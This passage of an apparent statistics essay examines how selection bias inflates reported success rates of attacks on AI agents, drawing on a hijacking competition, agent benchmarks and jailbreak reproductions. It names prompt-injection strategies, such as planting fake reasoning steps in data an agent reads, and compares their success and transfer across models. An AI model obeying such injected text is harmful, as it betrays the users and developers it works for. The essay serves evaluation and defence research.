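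CAISI then tried the attacks in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacks worked there too. This was a harder test than held-out tasks from Workspace, because the agent had different tools and kinds of data.

The same post also reports a rise from 57% to 80%, which has a different cause. CAISI made each attack 25 times on five injection tasks. The higher figure is an ASR@25, the share of scenarios in which at least one of 25 attempts succeeded, so it reflects persistence and doesn't correct for selection bias. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, the attack would have succeeded at least once in practically all of them, so the remaining 20% must be scenarios where it seldom or never works. The team could also use the same 25 attempts to remeasure the single-attempt rate by dividing all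 the successes by all the attempts.

### 2,679 successful attacks, run again

The largest published rerun comes from the public competition to hijack AI agents. The agents ran on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They then reran each attack once against every model.

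Many attacks failed when rerun, even against the model they had originally broken. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time, about as often as attacks on much weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL.

Whether 50% is high or low depends on how the success probabilities vary between attacks. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, a success picked at random from the competition will work again with probability:

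rerun rate = average of *p*² / average of *p*

The square appears because attacks with a higher *p* produce more of the original successes and also work again more often. Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0.5% in the competition. If every attack on it had a 0.5% chance, only 0.5% of the successes would work again. If 1% of the attacks worked half of the time and the rest never did, the competition rate would still be 0.5%, but half of the successes would work again. The reruns are much closer to the second case, so most of the successful attacks had found a real weakness, although many exploit it unreliably. The rerun rate for Opus 4.5 is rough, with a standard error of about 7.5 points, because only 44 of the 2,679 attacks were on that model.

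The competition's rules may also have lowered the rerun rates. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, so they could send the same text again until it worked. Dziemian and colleagues later removed duplicate attacks on the same model and scenario, which would have hidden some of those failures. They acknowledge that one rerun per attack is unreliable and would prefer several.

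Selecting individual successful attempts inflates the measured success rate much more than selecting the best strategy does. One successful attempt has a measured rate of 100% from a sample of one, so the rate can drop a lot when the attempt is repeated. A strategy's rate usually averages many attempts, so luck affects it far less. The drop from 100% to around 50% therefore does not mean that published success rates for strategies are twice as high as they should be.

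The result matters for developers who collect successful attacks, patch the system and then check how many still work. If half of those attacks would fail on a rerun without the patch, the success rate will fall from 100% to 50% even if the patch does nothing. To measure the patch's effect, developers have to rerun the same attacks on the old version too and compare the two reruns.

The reruns on other models measured how well attacks transfer. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also concludes that attacks on robust models tend to work on weaker ones but not the reverse. An attack can succeed more often on a new system than on the one it was chosen for, so its success rate there is weak evidence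 of how much the original success depended on luck.

Selection also affects comparisons between the rerun models. Across all the attacks, the success rate was 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. This comparison is slightly biased against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 344 of the attacks were selected because they had already broken it. But even if all 344 worked again, the others would still have succeeded against it about 37% of the time, so most of the difference remains.

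### A close race between strategies

Dziemian and colleagues also sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and ranked them by success rate. The top strategy, planting fake reasoning steps in the data that the agent reads, succeeded in 4.3% of 13,878 attempts. The second, telling the agent to skip its safety reasoning, succeeded in 4.1% of 13,494. If the attempts were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.24 percentage points, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger because the average attempt used four strategies at once and the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

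With samples this large, the winner's rate is much more reliable than its rank. If all 27 strategies were equally good and each had about 13,900 independent attempts, the highest observed rate would overstate the true rate by only about 0.3 percentage points on average. But if the true rates of the top two were 4.3% and 4.1%, a new test would need nearly 160,000 attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few developers would find that worthwhile, since they would have to defend against both strategies anyway.

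The leading strategy lost first place in the reruns. Its attacks succeeded 27% of the time, while three strategies that had ranked fourth, sixth and eighth reached around 30%. This is only weak evidence that its original lead was luck, because the reruns included only attacks that had already succeeded once. They measure how well a strategy's successful attacks transfer to all the models, while the original ranking measured how often new attacks succeed. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that fake reasoning may transfer less well because models format their reasoning differently. They also warn that most of the rerun attacks came from the less robust models.

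The ranking of the models also changed, for reasons other than luck. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable in the competition, where attacks on it succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts. In the reruns, Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were both more vulnerable than Gemini. To confirm the strategy ranking properly, researchers would need to hold the definitions of the leading strategies fixed, have people write new attacks of each kind for new scenarios, and count every attempt.

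### Thirty published attacks, rebuilt

If selection greatly inflated most published success rates, independent repetitions should produce lower rates on average. Fang and colleagues ran the broadest test of this. They built a system in which AI agents read a jailbreak paper, turn the method into working code and check the code against the paper. They then ran 30 attacks, each with the same goals and target model as in the original paper and, where feasible, the same judge.

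The new rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones. Fourteen attacks did better, fourteen did worse and two matched exactly. The differences ranged from −16 to +20 points, with an average size of 5.7. If the 30 attacks are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the average difference is about −3 to +3 points. This result would be hard to reconcile with average inflation of 10 points.

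Part of the close match comes from the procedure. When a rebuilt attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, the system tried again and kept the better version. Attacks that scored too high got no second try. For six attacks with large shortfalls, the second try reduced the average gap from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without it, the overall average difference would have been around −1.5 points, still small, instead of +0.26.

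Some rebuilt attacks were also stronger than the originals. Fang and colleagues attribute the largest gain, 20 points, partly to better handling of failed attempts. Such improvements can hide inflation in the published rates. Errors in rebuilding, however, lower the measured rate, so a low result may mean that the team rebuilt the attack incorrectly. On five attacks, the agents averaged a 66.5% success rate from the paper alone and 86.3% when they also had the original code, while the published average was 77.0%. To check for errors, Fang and colleagues audited four of the rebuilt attacks by hand against the originals, and all four passed.

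Sorting the attacks by published rate shows some sign of selection. Fifteen of the attacks had published rates of 90% or more, and these fell by an average of 3.2 points. The other fifteen rose by an average of 3.7. Luck in the highest published rates would produce this pattern, although a rate near 100% also has little room to rise. Someone who picks the most successful attack from a list of papers should probably expect it to do slightly worse than its published rate.

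The comparison also doesn't test for some kinds of inflation. Fang and colleagues used the same sets of goals as the papers, so any tailoring of the attacks to those goals would raise both the published and the reproduced rates. They took each paper's result for its most recent GPT model, which may not be the highest rate in the paper. Half of the published rates were at least 90%, where the standard error is small and selection has less effect. The results are good evidence that these attacks work about as well as reported under the same conditions, but they don't show how well the attacks would work on new goals.

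### Keeping held-out data fresh

Reserving attempts for confirmation leaves fewer for the search, but in small tests the shortage of scenarios is a bigger problem. Splitting a 14-scenario benchmark evenly leaves seven scenarios for choosing a strategy and seven for confirming it, and one more success among seven raises the success rate by about 14 percentage points. The team may have to settle for new responses on scenarios it has already used, or adjust the original rate without new data.

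Held-out goals also stop being fresh once the results influence the team's choices. Suppose the team in the running example retests its top three strategies on the same 100 held-out goals and quotes the highest rate. If all three have a true rate of 20% and independent errors, the quoted rate will average about 23.4%. If the team retests all twenty, the average is back to 27.5%. The team can avoid this by publishing all the retested rates or by choosing a single strategy before looking at the held-out goals. Refining a strategy after a disappointing retest and then testing it again on the same goals also reuses them, and this is harder to spot in a report.

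In 2015 Dwork and co-authors proposed the reusable holdout, a method for using held-out data many times. The analyst asks for a quantity, such as a strategy's success rate, and an algorithm calculates it on both the development data and the held-out data. If the two values are close, the analyst sees only the development value and learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the held-out value with random noise added. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering after a set number of large differences. The noise makes each answer less precise, so the method suits large datasets better than a list of 100 goals, where the standard error is already 4 points.

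Red teams can instead keep collecting new goals, much as DISCO sends new queries in every round. The organizers of the hijacking competition plan to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios. AI developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to train their defences, while the organizers keep the rest for future evaluations (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*).

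Training the system on the attacks makes the winner's result harder to confirm later, because the system has changed. If the winner scored 28% on the old version and 12% on new goals after an update, nobody can tell how much of the drop is due to luck and how much to the update. To separate the two, the team needs access to the old version, or at least a fresh measurement from before the update. A low score for the same attack after the update also doesn't show that the weakness is gone, since a slightly different attack may still exploit it.

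### When splitting the data does not help

Fresh data removes chance errors only if its outcomes are real. Bastani and colleagues, whose refugee simulation produced large but false gains, prove that the winner's curse can persist after the data is split if a fitted model supplies the outcomes.

This situation arises when nobody can observe what another decision would have led to. For example, historical records show how each refugee fared in one city, but not how they would have fared in another. Analysts therefore fit a model to predict the missing outcomes, choose the assignment rule that the model rates highest, and use a model again to estimate the rule's benefit. Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 such papers in *Management Science* and found that 53 evaluated their decisions this way. Four of those 53 used separate data to fit the evaluation model.

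In one of their proofs, the benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line with the dose, peaks at 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data with doses chosen at random, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of about 6% of the peak benefit. Because the line keeps rising, the analyst picks the maximum dose. The predicted benefit there is 99.5% of the peak, but the true benefit is zero. Refitting on separate data gives the same line and the same false prediction.

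The average estimate equals the true benefit plus the model's average error on the decisions the analyst chose. Splitting the data removes the chance part of this error, because a chance error in one sample does not recur in the other. A systematic error recurs in both, and searching for the best decision tends to select decisions that this error makes look better than they are. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model could represent the true relationship, because methods that prevent a model from fitting noise also bias its predictions.

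Their result does not apply when someone chooses among a fixed list of options and measures each directly. A red team that runs its frozen strategy against the real system is measuring directly, except that an automated judge may make errors. The team would no longer be measuring directly if it chose the strategy with the highest ASR@1,000 predicted from 100 attempts per goal, then confirmed the choice by fitting the same kind of curve to 100 fresh attempts per goal. If the curve overestimates the success rate for that type of strategy, the confirmation will too. To measure ASR@1,000 directly, the team would have to make all 1,000 attempts per goal.

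The critique also does not show that real refugee programs achieve nothing. After Bastani and colleagues shared it privately, one of the research groups they had criticized produced new estimates from actual outcomes, and these showed a gain.

### Averaging over many splits

The result of a single split depends on which goals happened to fall in each part. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues propose a method called SIREN that averages over many splits. It was designed for prompts and small programs that improve a language model's score on a test, but the same steps would work for attack strategies:

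1. The team finishes its search and freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. It runs every candidate on a separate pool of test items that the search did not use.
3. It divides the pool at random into two halves. Scores on the first half determine how much weight each candidate gets, and scores on the second half measure performance.
4. It repeats the division, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

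Each item helps choose among the candidates in some splits and measure performance in others, but never both in the same split. The team needs to run each candidate on each item only once, because it can make every split from the same table of results. Ten splits of one pool are not independent tests, so an interval calculated from the spread between them would be wrong. SIREN instead estimates how much each item influenced the final average, both directly and through the weights, and calculates the interval from the variation between items.

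In each split, SIREN gives every candidate a weight proportional to exp(score/*τ*) instead of picking the top one. The parameter *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this makes the weights nearly equal. Two candidates scoring 30% and 20% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%, for a combined result of about 25.3%. With this setting, SIREN estimates something close to the shortlist's average score.

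Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They used 11 open-weight models, four search budgets and two ways of searching for better prompts: random search and a tool called DSPy. The table shows how far each reported score was, on average, from a reference value that uses SIREN's own weighting, in percentage points:

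| Questions and search | Winner, same data | Winner, one split | Winner, ten splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

SIREN looks by far the most accurate, but the reference favours it. Choosing the top candidate works better than mixing the whole shortlist, so a correct estimate of the winner's performance should be higher than the reference. Zhang and colleagues note that the other methods' differences from the reference therefore combine estimation error with the performance gap between the two rules.

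The winner's curse is smaller than the first column suggests. The ten-split average is an unbiased estimate of how a winner chosen on half of the pool would perform on new items, and a winner chosen on the whole pool should do at least as well on average. Luck can therefore have added at most about 0.7 to 0.9 points to the winner's score, which is the gap between the first and third columns.

Even small errors can change a decision when the alternatives are close. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each method correctly showed whether the tuned prompts beat the default. Across 176 combinations, the winner's score on the same data was right 109 times and SIREN was right 167 times, again judged by SIREN's own reference.

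A red team that wants to know how dangerous its strongest attack is would have to set *τ* much lower. At 0.02, the candidate scoring 30% would get more than 99% of the weight. But SIREN's intervals rely on the weights changing smoothly with the scores, so they become less reliable as the method gets closer to picking a single winner. In simulations with nearly tied candidates, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time, but this fell to 89.8% when the method picked a single winner in each split. Different splits can also pick different winners, and the average then describes the team's way of choosing an attack rather than the success rate of any single strategy in the report.

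## Shrinking the winner's rate and adjusting its interval without new data

A red team can't always retest its winning strategy. The developer may have changed the system, or the team may have spent its budget. The team can still correct the winner's success rate using the results of the other strategies. If most of them scored around 20%, a winning score of 35% is probably partly luck, and the true rate is more likely to lie between the two.

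Shrinkage moves each measured rate toward the average of all the strategies, and moves it further when the rate is noisier:

corrected rate = average + *w* × (measured rate − average), where *w* = *t*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

As before, *s* is the standard error and *t* is the standard deviation of the true rates. The weight *w* is therefore the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from real differences. Suppose the average is 20%, *t* is 5 points, *s* is 4 points and the winner's measured rate is 35%. The weight is 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61, and the corrected rate is 20 + 0.61 × 15, or about 29%. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, the winner's true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 23% and 35%.

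### Eighteen baseball players

In 1961 the statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein proved that shrinkage helps even when nobody knows how much the true values vary. If someone measures at least three quantities with the same standard error, shrinking the measurements by the right amount gives a smaller total squared error, on average, than leaving them alone. This holds whatever the true values are. A version that shrinks toward the average of the measurements needs at least four quantities and uses the weight:

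*w* = 1 − (*m* − 3) × *s*² / *D*

Here *m* is the number of quantities and *D* is the sum of their squared distances from the average.

Bradley Efron and Carl Morris made the result famous in the 1970s with the batting averages of 18 baseball players. A batting average is the share of at-bats that produce a hit, so it is the same kind of number as an attack success rate. After 45 at-bats each in 1970, the players averaged 26.5%. Most of the differences between them were consistent with luck, so the formula gave each player's own average a weight of only 0.21. Efron and Morris compared the raw and shrunken averages with the players' results over the rest of the season. Shrinkage cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and improved the estimates for 16 of the 18 players.

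The leading player, Roberto Clemente, batted 40.0% in his first 45 at-bats. Shrinkage gave a lower estimate of 29.4%, but he batted 34.6% for the rest of the season. His early average was 5.4 percentage points too high, and the shrunken estimate was 5.2 points too low. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error across all the players, so the estimate for an exceptional player can be far too low.

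### Estimating the spread from the results

A Bayesian prior is the distribution of true rates assumed before seeing a strategy's own result. Empirical Bayes methods estimate it from the measured rates of all the strategies. The variance of those rates should be about *s*² + *t*², so subtracting *s*² gives an estimate of *t*². If twenty measured rates have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, their variance is about 41, and subtracting 16 leaves 25, which gives a *t* of 5. In the running example, the variance would be close to 16, so the estimate of *t* would be near zero, and the correction would move a winner measured at 28% almost back to 20%.

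Twenty strategies give only a rough estimate of the spread, because the standard error of the variance is about a third of its value. If the true variance is 41, a team could easily estimate 28 or 54, and would then correct a measured 35% to 26% or 31%, respectively. In the running example, a team that estimated a variance of 21 instead of 16 would correct 28% only to about 22%.

Using the wrong *s* also distorts the result. If the strategies' errors have a correlation of 0.5 because they share the same goals, the team should subtract only 8 from the variance of 41, since the shared part of the error does not spread the measured rates apart. The weight is then 0.80 and the corrected rate is 32%. Subtracting the full 16 would make the correction too large. Shrinkage does not remove the shared error itself, such as error caused by a list with too many easy goals, and it cannot detect a strategy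 that won by confusing the judge.

With enough data, shrinkage hardly changes the winner's rate. In Franco's large evaluation of Opus 4.8, the same formula would lower the 8.52% rate for tree search by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Rare successes

When successes are rare or the strategies have different numbers of attempts, a Beta distribution is a more convenient prior than a normal curve. It keeps every rate between 0 and 1, and the corrected rate for *k* successes in *n* attempts is:

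corrected rate = (*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The prior has the same effect as *a* + *b* earlier attempts, of which *a* succeeded. An average of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points give *a* = 12.6 and *b* = 50.4. The estimated rate for a strategy with 35 successes in 100 attempts is then 47.6/163, or about 29%, as before. A strategy with 7 successes in 20 attempts has the same measured rate, but its estimate is only 24% because it has less data of its own.

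For a well-defended system, suppose *a* is 1 and *b* is 99, so true rates average 1%. A winner with 4 successes in 100 attempts then has a corrected rate of 2.5%, with a 95% range from about 0.8% to 5.1%. A strategy with no successes in 100 attempts has a corrected rate of 0.5%, which is more believable than zero. The Beta curve is convenient but may not fit, as the tests of repeated attempts showed.

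Tweedie's formula avoids choosing a shape for the prior. Efron applied it to selection bias in 2011. If the chance errors are normal, then:

corrected rate = measured rate + *s*² × (slope of log *f* at the measured rate)

Here *f* is the density of the measured rates, which is high where many strategies scored and low where few did. Above the average rate, *f* usually falls, so the correction lowers the rate. In the example with *s* = 4 and *t* = 5, the slope of log *f* at 35% is −15/41. Multiplying it by *s*² = 16 gives a correction of −5.9 points, which again lowers the rate to about 29%.

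Geneticists use the formula when they search the genome for variants linked to a disease. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) explains that researchers can use it without knowing how the true effects are distributed, provided they can estimate the density of the measured effects. Genetic studies test enough variants to estimate that density. The correction for the winner depends on the slope at the far end of the density curve, which a red team with twenty strategies can't estimate because it may have only one strategy there.

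### Does a Bayesian estimate need a correction for selection?

The shrinkage formula does not include the number of strategies, so a measured rate of 35% shrinks to 29% whether the team tried only that strategy or picked it as the best of a hundred. Philip Dawid explained in 1994 why this holds for Bayesian estimates in general. They already take all the data into account, and the choice of winner depends only on those data, so knowing that a strategy won adds no information.

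Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated the claim with simulated drug experiments. Each experiment tested ten drugs, with a prior and noise level that gave a weight of 0.2. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 experiments and the highest-scoring drug in another 500. The winners had higher scores, but a given score predicted the same true effect in both groups, with estimated weights of 0.19 and 0.20.

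The bias still grows with the number of strategies, but so does the correction, because the formula subtracts more from a higher rate. If the prior is right, the correction equals the bias on average.

Dawid himself warned that the usual priors contain an "unreasonable determinism". Senn explains that someone who assumes a normal prior with a known average and spread is claiming to know the distribution of every drug that could ever be tested. The other nine drugs then add no information, because using the prior already amounts to comparing the winner with an unlimited number of others.

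If the prior is wrong, the corrected rate is no longer immune to selection bias. Suppose a team assumes that *t* is 5 when all twenty strategies really have a true rate of 20%. The winner's measured rate averages 27.5%, and the correction lowers this to 24.6%, which leaves more than half of the bias.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) found much larger failures in simulations based on real data about American neighbourhoods. The task was to pick, in each of 50 urban areas, the neighbourhoods where children from poor families go on to earn the most. Empirical Bayes intervals with a normal prior contained the true average for the chosen neighbourhoods only 1% of the time in one area and over 80% in another. The intervals tended to contain it less often where the true values were further from a normal distribution.

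Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, explain that if the prior resembles the actual distribution of true values, Bayesian intervals contain the true value at about their stated rate, averaged over all the possible winners. They may still miss it most of the time for a particular winner, such as a very weak strategy that came first by extraordinary luck.

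### A new attack unlike the rest

Shrinkage can also hide a real weakness. Suppose nineteen strategies reword requests in familiar ways, while the twentieth exploits a previously unnoticed flaw. Its true and measured success rates are both 50%. With an average of 20% and a *t* of 5, the formula lowers the estimate to 38%. On the well-defended system with a 1% average, a new attack that succeeded on 30 of 100 goals would get a corrected rate of 15.5%.

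In such a case, the measured rate is evidence that the prior is wrong, because under the normal prior the chance of measuring 50% for a strategy is less than one in 500,000. A team that estimated the spread from all twenty results would partly avoid the mistake, because the outlier would raise the team's estimate of *t* to about 8. The team would then correct 50% to about 45%, but would shrink the rates of the nineteen familiar strategies too little.

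One remedy is a heavy-tailed prior, which allows for a few strategies far from the average. Suppose the team assumes that 95% of strategies come from the normal prior, and that the other 5% could have any true rate from 0% to 100%. These are the corrected rates:

| Measured rate | Normal prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 29% | 30% |
| 40% | 32% | 36% |
| 50% | 38% | 50% |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, a measured 35% most likely comes from an ordinary strategy with some luck, and a measured 50% stays at 50%. Corrections to rates in between depend on the assumption that 5% of strategies are unusual, which is a guess. If the team assumed 1% instead, it would correct 40% to 34% rather than 36%. Twenty strategies are too few to tell which assumption is right.

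The other remedy is to sort the strategies into groups and shrink each strategy's rate toward its group's average. Clemente had won four batting titles before the 1970 season, so leading hitters would have been a better comparison for him than the average player. Red teams could group strategies by how they work, for example by separating single rewritten prompts from long conversations.

Senn gives an example of how much the grouping can matter. One drug in a class has a measured effect of 3, while the others average 1. Ignoring the class gives a corrected effect of 2. If all drugs in the class have the same true effect and the researcher has tested 100 of them, the corrected effect falls to about 1. If their true effects differ a lot, it can be slightly above 2. The researcher cannot tell from a single class how similar drugs in the same class usually are compared with drugs in other classes,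 so has to rely partly on experience.

The team needs to choose the groups before it sees the results. Otherwise it could put the winner in a group of its own and keep its high measured rate. A strategy that really is the only one of its kind has no group average to shrink toward, so the team can only report its measured rate with a wide interval or test it again.

### Intervals that cover every strategy

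In the running example, an ordinary 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus about 8 points. The winner's interval contains its true rate of 20% only about 60% of the time. This is because the interval includes 20% only if none of the twenty measured rates is more than 1.96 standard errors too high, which has probability 0.975²⁰.

Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all twenty contain their strategies' true rates in 95% of repetitions. The winner's interval therefore contains its true rate at least 95% of the time, however the team chose the winner, and the method needs no prior. If the errors are independent, each interval must contain its true rate 0.95^(1/20) = 99.74% of the time, which takes a margin of 3.02 standard errors, or about 12 points. A winner that measures 28% gets an interval from 16% to 40%. But the team has to count every strategy that could have won. If it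 measured 800 versions in all, including those it discarded, the margin grows to 16 points.

Only the lower limit needs that widening, to 12 points below the measured rate. The upper limit can stay at 8 points above it. As the earlier proof of the bias showed, the winner's error is always at least as large as the error of the strategy that is truly best. The winner's measured rate is therefore more than 1.96 standard errors too low at most 2.5% of the time, the same as for a single strategy. The interval for 28% then runs from 16% to 36%.

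A symmetric interval centred on an inflated figure has to be wide enough to make up for the inflation. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, studied this weakness in three settings, including choosing the highest of several measurements. In each, they found another valid method with narrower intervals. In some cases, its intervals were narrower than even the narrowest valid symmetric interval, which nobody could calculate without knowing the true values.

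### Intervals that allow for having won

To calculate a conditional interval, the team considers only the repetitions in which this strategy wins. Its measured rate in those repetitions must be above the runner-up's, so the rate follows a truncated normal distribution, a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's rate cut off. For each possible true rate, the team calculates the probability that the measured rate would be 28% or more, given that the strategy beat the runner-up. The interval contains the true rates for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

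The result depends heavily on the runner-up. The table shows 95% intervals for a winner that measures 28% in the running example, with negative limits set to zero. The last column shows a hybrid interval, which combines the conditional and simultaneous methods:

| Runner-up | Ordinary | Simultaneous | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% to 36% | 16% to 40% | 19% to 36% | 18% to 36% |
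| 24% | 20% to 36% | 16% to 40% | 12% to 36% | 14% to 36% |
| 26% | 20% to 36% | 16% to 40% | 0% to 35% | 13% to 35% |
| 27% | 20% to 36% | 16% to 40% | 0% to 34% | 13% to 34% |

The conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one when the runner-up is far behind, because luck probably did not decide the winner. If the runner-up is close, the interval has practically no lower limit. A very weak strategy would seldom beat the runner-up, but when it did, it would probably win narrowly, so a narrow win is no evidence against a very low true rate. In the running example, the average gap between the top two strategies is just under 2 points, so a conditional interval will often be useless.

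Hoff and Tokdar proved that, for normally distributed measurements, any method whose intervals contain the true value exactly 95% of the time for each particular winner, whatever the true values are, produces intervals of infinite average width. Success rates must lie between 0% and 100%, so their intervals can't be infinitely wide, but they can cover most of that range.

Sood shows that when the question is only whether the winner beats a baseline, the conditional method simplifies to dividing the smallest p-value by the second smallest and checking whether the result is at most 5%. This works because, if the leading strategies are no better than the baseline, the smallest p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the second smallest. With a baseline of 20%, a winner with 28 successes in 100 has a p-value of 3.4%, and a runner-up with 27 has a p-value of 5.6%. The ratio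 is 61%, so the winner fails the test. Even a winner with 33 successes would pass only if the runner-up had 28 or fewer.

Whether readers need a conditional interval depends on how they will use it. Hoff and Tokdar give the example of a county that uses test scores to identify an underperforming school. The superintendent may be satisfied if the intervals are right 95% of the time across all the schools that might come out lowest, but the staff of the school that does come out lowest want an interval that is right 95% of the time when the county singles out their school. Similarly, a regulator who reads many red-team reports may need only intervals that are right 95% of the time on average, while a developer deciding whether to redesign a product around one attack has more reason to want a conditional interval.

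### The hybrid interval

Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid interval unless a team specifically needs the conditional guarantee. To build it, the team first calculates a very wide simultaneous interval that is right 99.5% of the time. It then calculates a conditional interval, assuming the true rate lies inside the wide one, and makes it slightly wider than usual so that the two steps together are wrong at most 5% of the time. With twenty strategies, the wide interval extends about 15 points on either side of the measured rate, so the hybrid can never extend further than that. In the running example, the hybrid's lower limit is still 13% when the top strategies have similar measured rates.

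In return, the hybrid is right 95% of the time only on average, not for each particular winner. Hoff and Tokdar found that when a weak group wins by luck, the hybrid does no better than ordinary simultaneous intervals. Sood compares it with a simpler approach, in which the team splits the 5% error allowance between a simultaneous and a conditional limit and uses whichever is better. The hybrid always does better, but not by much. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found the hybrid's intervals wider than necessary.

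Andrews and colleagues applied the methods to JOBSTART, an American trial of job training for young people who had left high school without graduating. Twelve of the 13 sites showed little effect, but participants at a centre in San Jose earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years of the study. The government then tried to copy the programme at 12 new sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than the control group, a difference well within the margin of error. The conditional and hybrid methods changed the San Jose estimate by at most $3, because that site was so far ahead of the others. The winner's curse therefore cannot explain the failure to replicate the result, and the San Jose programme probably had advantages that the new sites could not reproduce. The standard errors in this analysis are estimates, since the original ones were no longer available,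 but Andrews and colleagues found that plausible errors in them would not change the conclusion.

The neighbourhood data gave a different result, because many neighbourhoods had similar scores. The table shows the estimated gain in adult income, in percentile points, for children who move to the selected neighbourhoods, averaged over the 50 urban areas:

| Method | Estimated gain | Width of interval |
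|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The hybrid interval is three times as wide as the ordinary one but still clearly indicates a gain. The conditional interval is so wide that it would often not show whether there was a gain.

### Adding randomness to the selection

A method from July 2026 keeps the conditional guarantee and avoids most of the extra width by changing how the team picks the winner. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, have the team draw the winner at random, with much better odds for strategies that scored higher. When there is one winner, the probability of drawing a strategy is proportional to:

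exp(measured rate / (*τ* × *σ*))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured rates and *τ* controls the randomness. The formula has the same form as the weights in SIREN, but the team uses it to draw one strategy instead of averaging over all strategies.

The random draw removes the sharp cutoff at the runner-up's rate. A strategy with a measured rate slightly below the runner-up's could still have won, with a lower probability. Because the team designed the draw, it knows that probability exactly for every possible measured rate. The team multiplies the normal curve by the probability of selection and calculates the interval from the result. The interval then has a meaningful lower limit even when the top two measured rates are close.

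The team sets *τ* by deciding how much measured performance it is willing to give up. If the acceptable average loss is *q* standard deviations, *τ* is *q* divided by the natural logarithm of the number of possible choices. With twenty strategies and *q* = 1, *τ* is 0.33. If the twenty rates in the running example are spread out in a typical way, the team will draw the strategy with the highest rate about two times in three. The measured rate of the strategy it draws will be about 1 point below the highest on average, well within the limit of one standard deviation (about 4 points).

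For normally distributed measurements, the interval contains the true value exactly 95% of the time for each particular winner. This does not contradict Hoff and Tokdar's proof, which applies when the highest measurement always wins. For success rates, the guarantee is approximate and improves with more attempts, and its proof requires the true rates to stay a fixed distance from 0% and 100%. The method is therefore least reliable for well-defended systems on which most attacks almost never work.

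Bakshi and colleagues compared their intervals with three alternatives in simulations that selected the top three of ten or twenty options. The table shows how much longer the conditional intervals based on a truncated distribution were than the new ones. In the first column of results, the third and fourth options were nearly tied, and in the second they were two standard errors apart:

| Simulated data | Nearly tied | Well separated |
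|---|---|---|
| Normally distributed measurements | 452.5% longer | 98.9% longer |
| Success rates | 70.3% longer | 18.5% longer |
| Paired comparisons | 101.5% longer | 29.6% longer |
| Importance of features in a model | 254.0% longer | 133.5% longer |

The example closest to red teaming simulated success rates for ten options with 100 attempts each. In the nearly tied case, the true rates ran from about 28% to 35%. The new intervals were as short as or shorter than those from a recent simultaneous method. Splitting the data in half gave intervals of similar or greater length and picked options with clearly lower scores. The comparison did not include the hybrid of Andrews and colleagues, which is the most obvious alternative for a team that needs only the average guarantee. Bakshi and colleagues checked the guarantee for a particular winner in only one example, with normal data. For the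 other three kinds of data, they reported how often the intervals were right on average.

A red team would have to accept that its headline attack might not have the highest measured rate. It could still publish the full table of results, but the interval would apply only to the strategy it drew. It would also have to draw only once, because redrawing until it got the highest-scoring strategy would invalidate the guarantee.

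Bakshi and colleagues also propose the method for leaderboards that rank AI models by comparing them in pairs. They tested this use, listed in the table as paired comparisons, only in a simulated tournament. Each pair of the ten players played ten games, some of which were draws. A statistical model estimated each player's strength from the results, and the method then selected three winners and calculated intervals for their strengths. On a real leaderboard, the calculation would also have to include any private versions that suppliers tested before the ranking, or the interval would still be too high.

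## The remedies compared

The remedies for selection bias support different claims, so a red team has to decide what it wants to claim about its strongest attack before choosing a remedy. For example, a correction for multiple tests can justify saying that the attack beats a baseline, but not that it works 28% of the time. The table lists the main options. In cross-fitting, the team chooses a strategy on one half of the data and measures it on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

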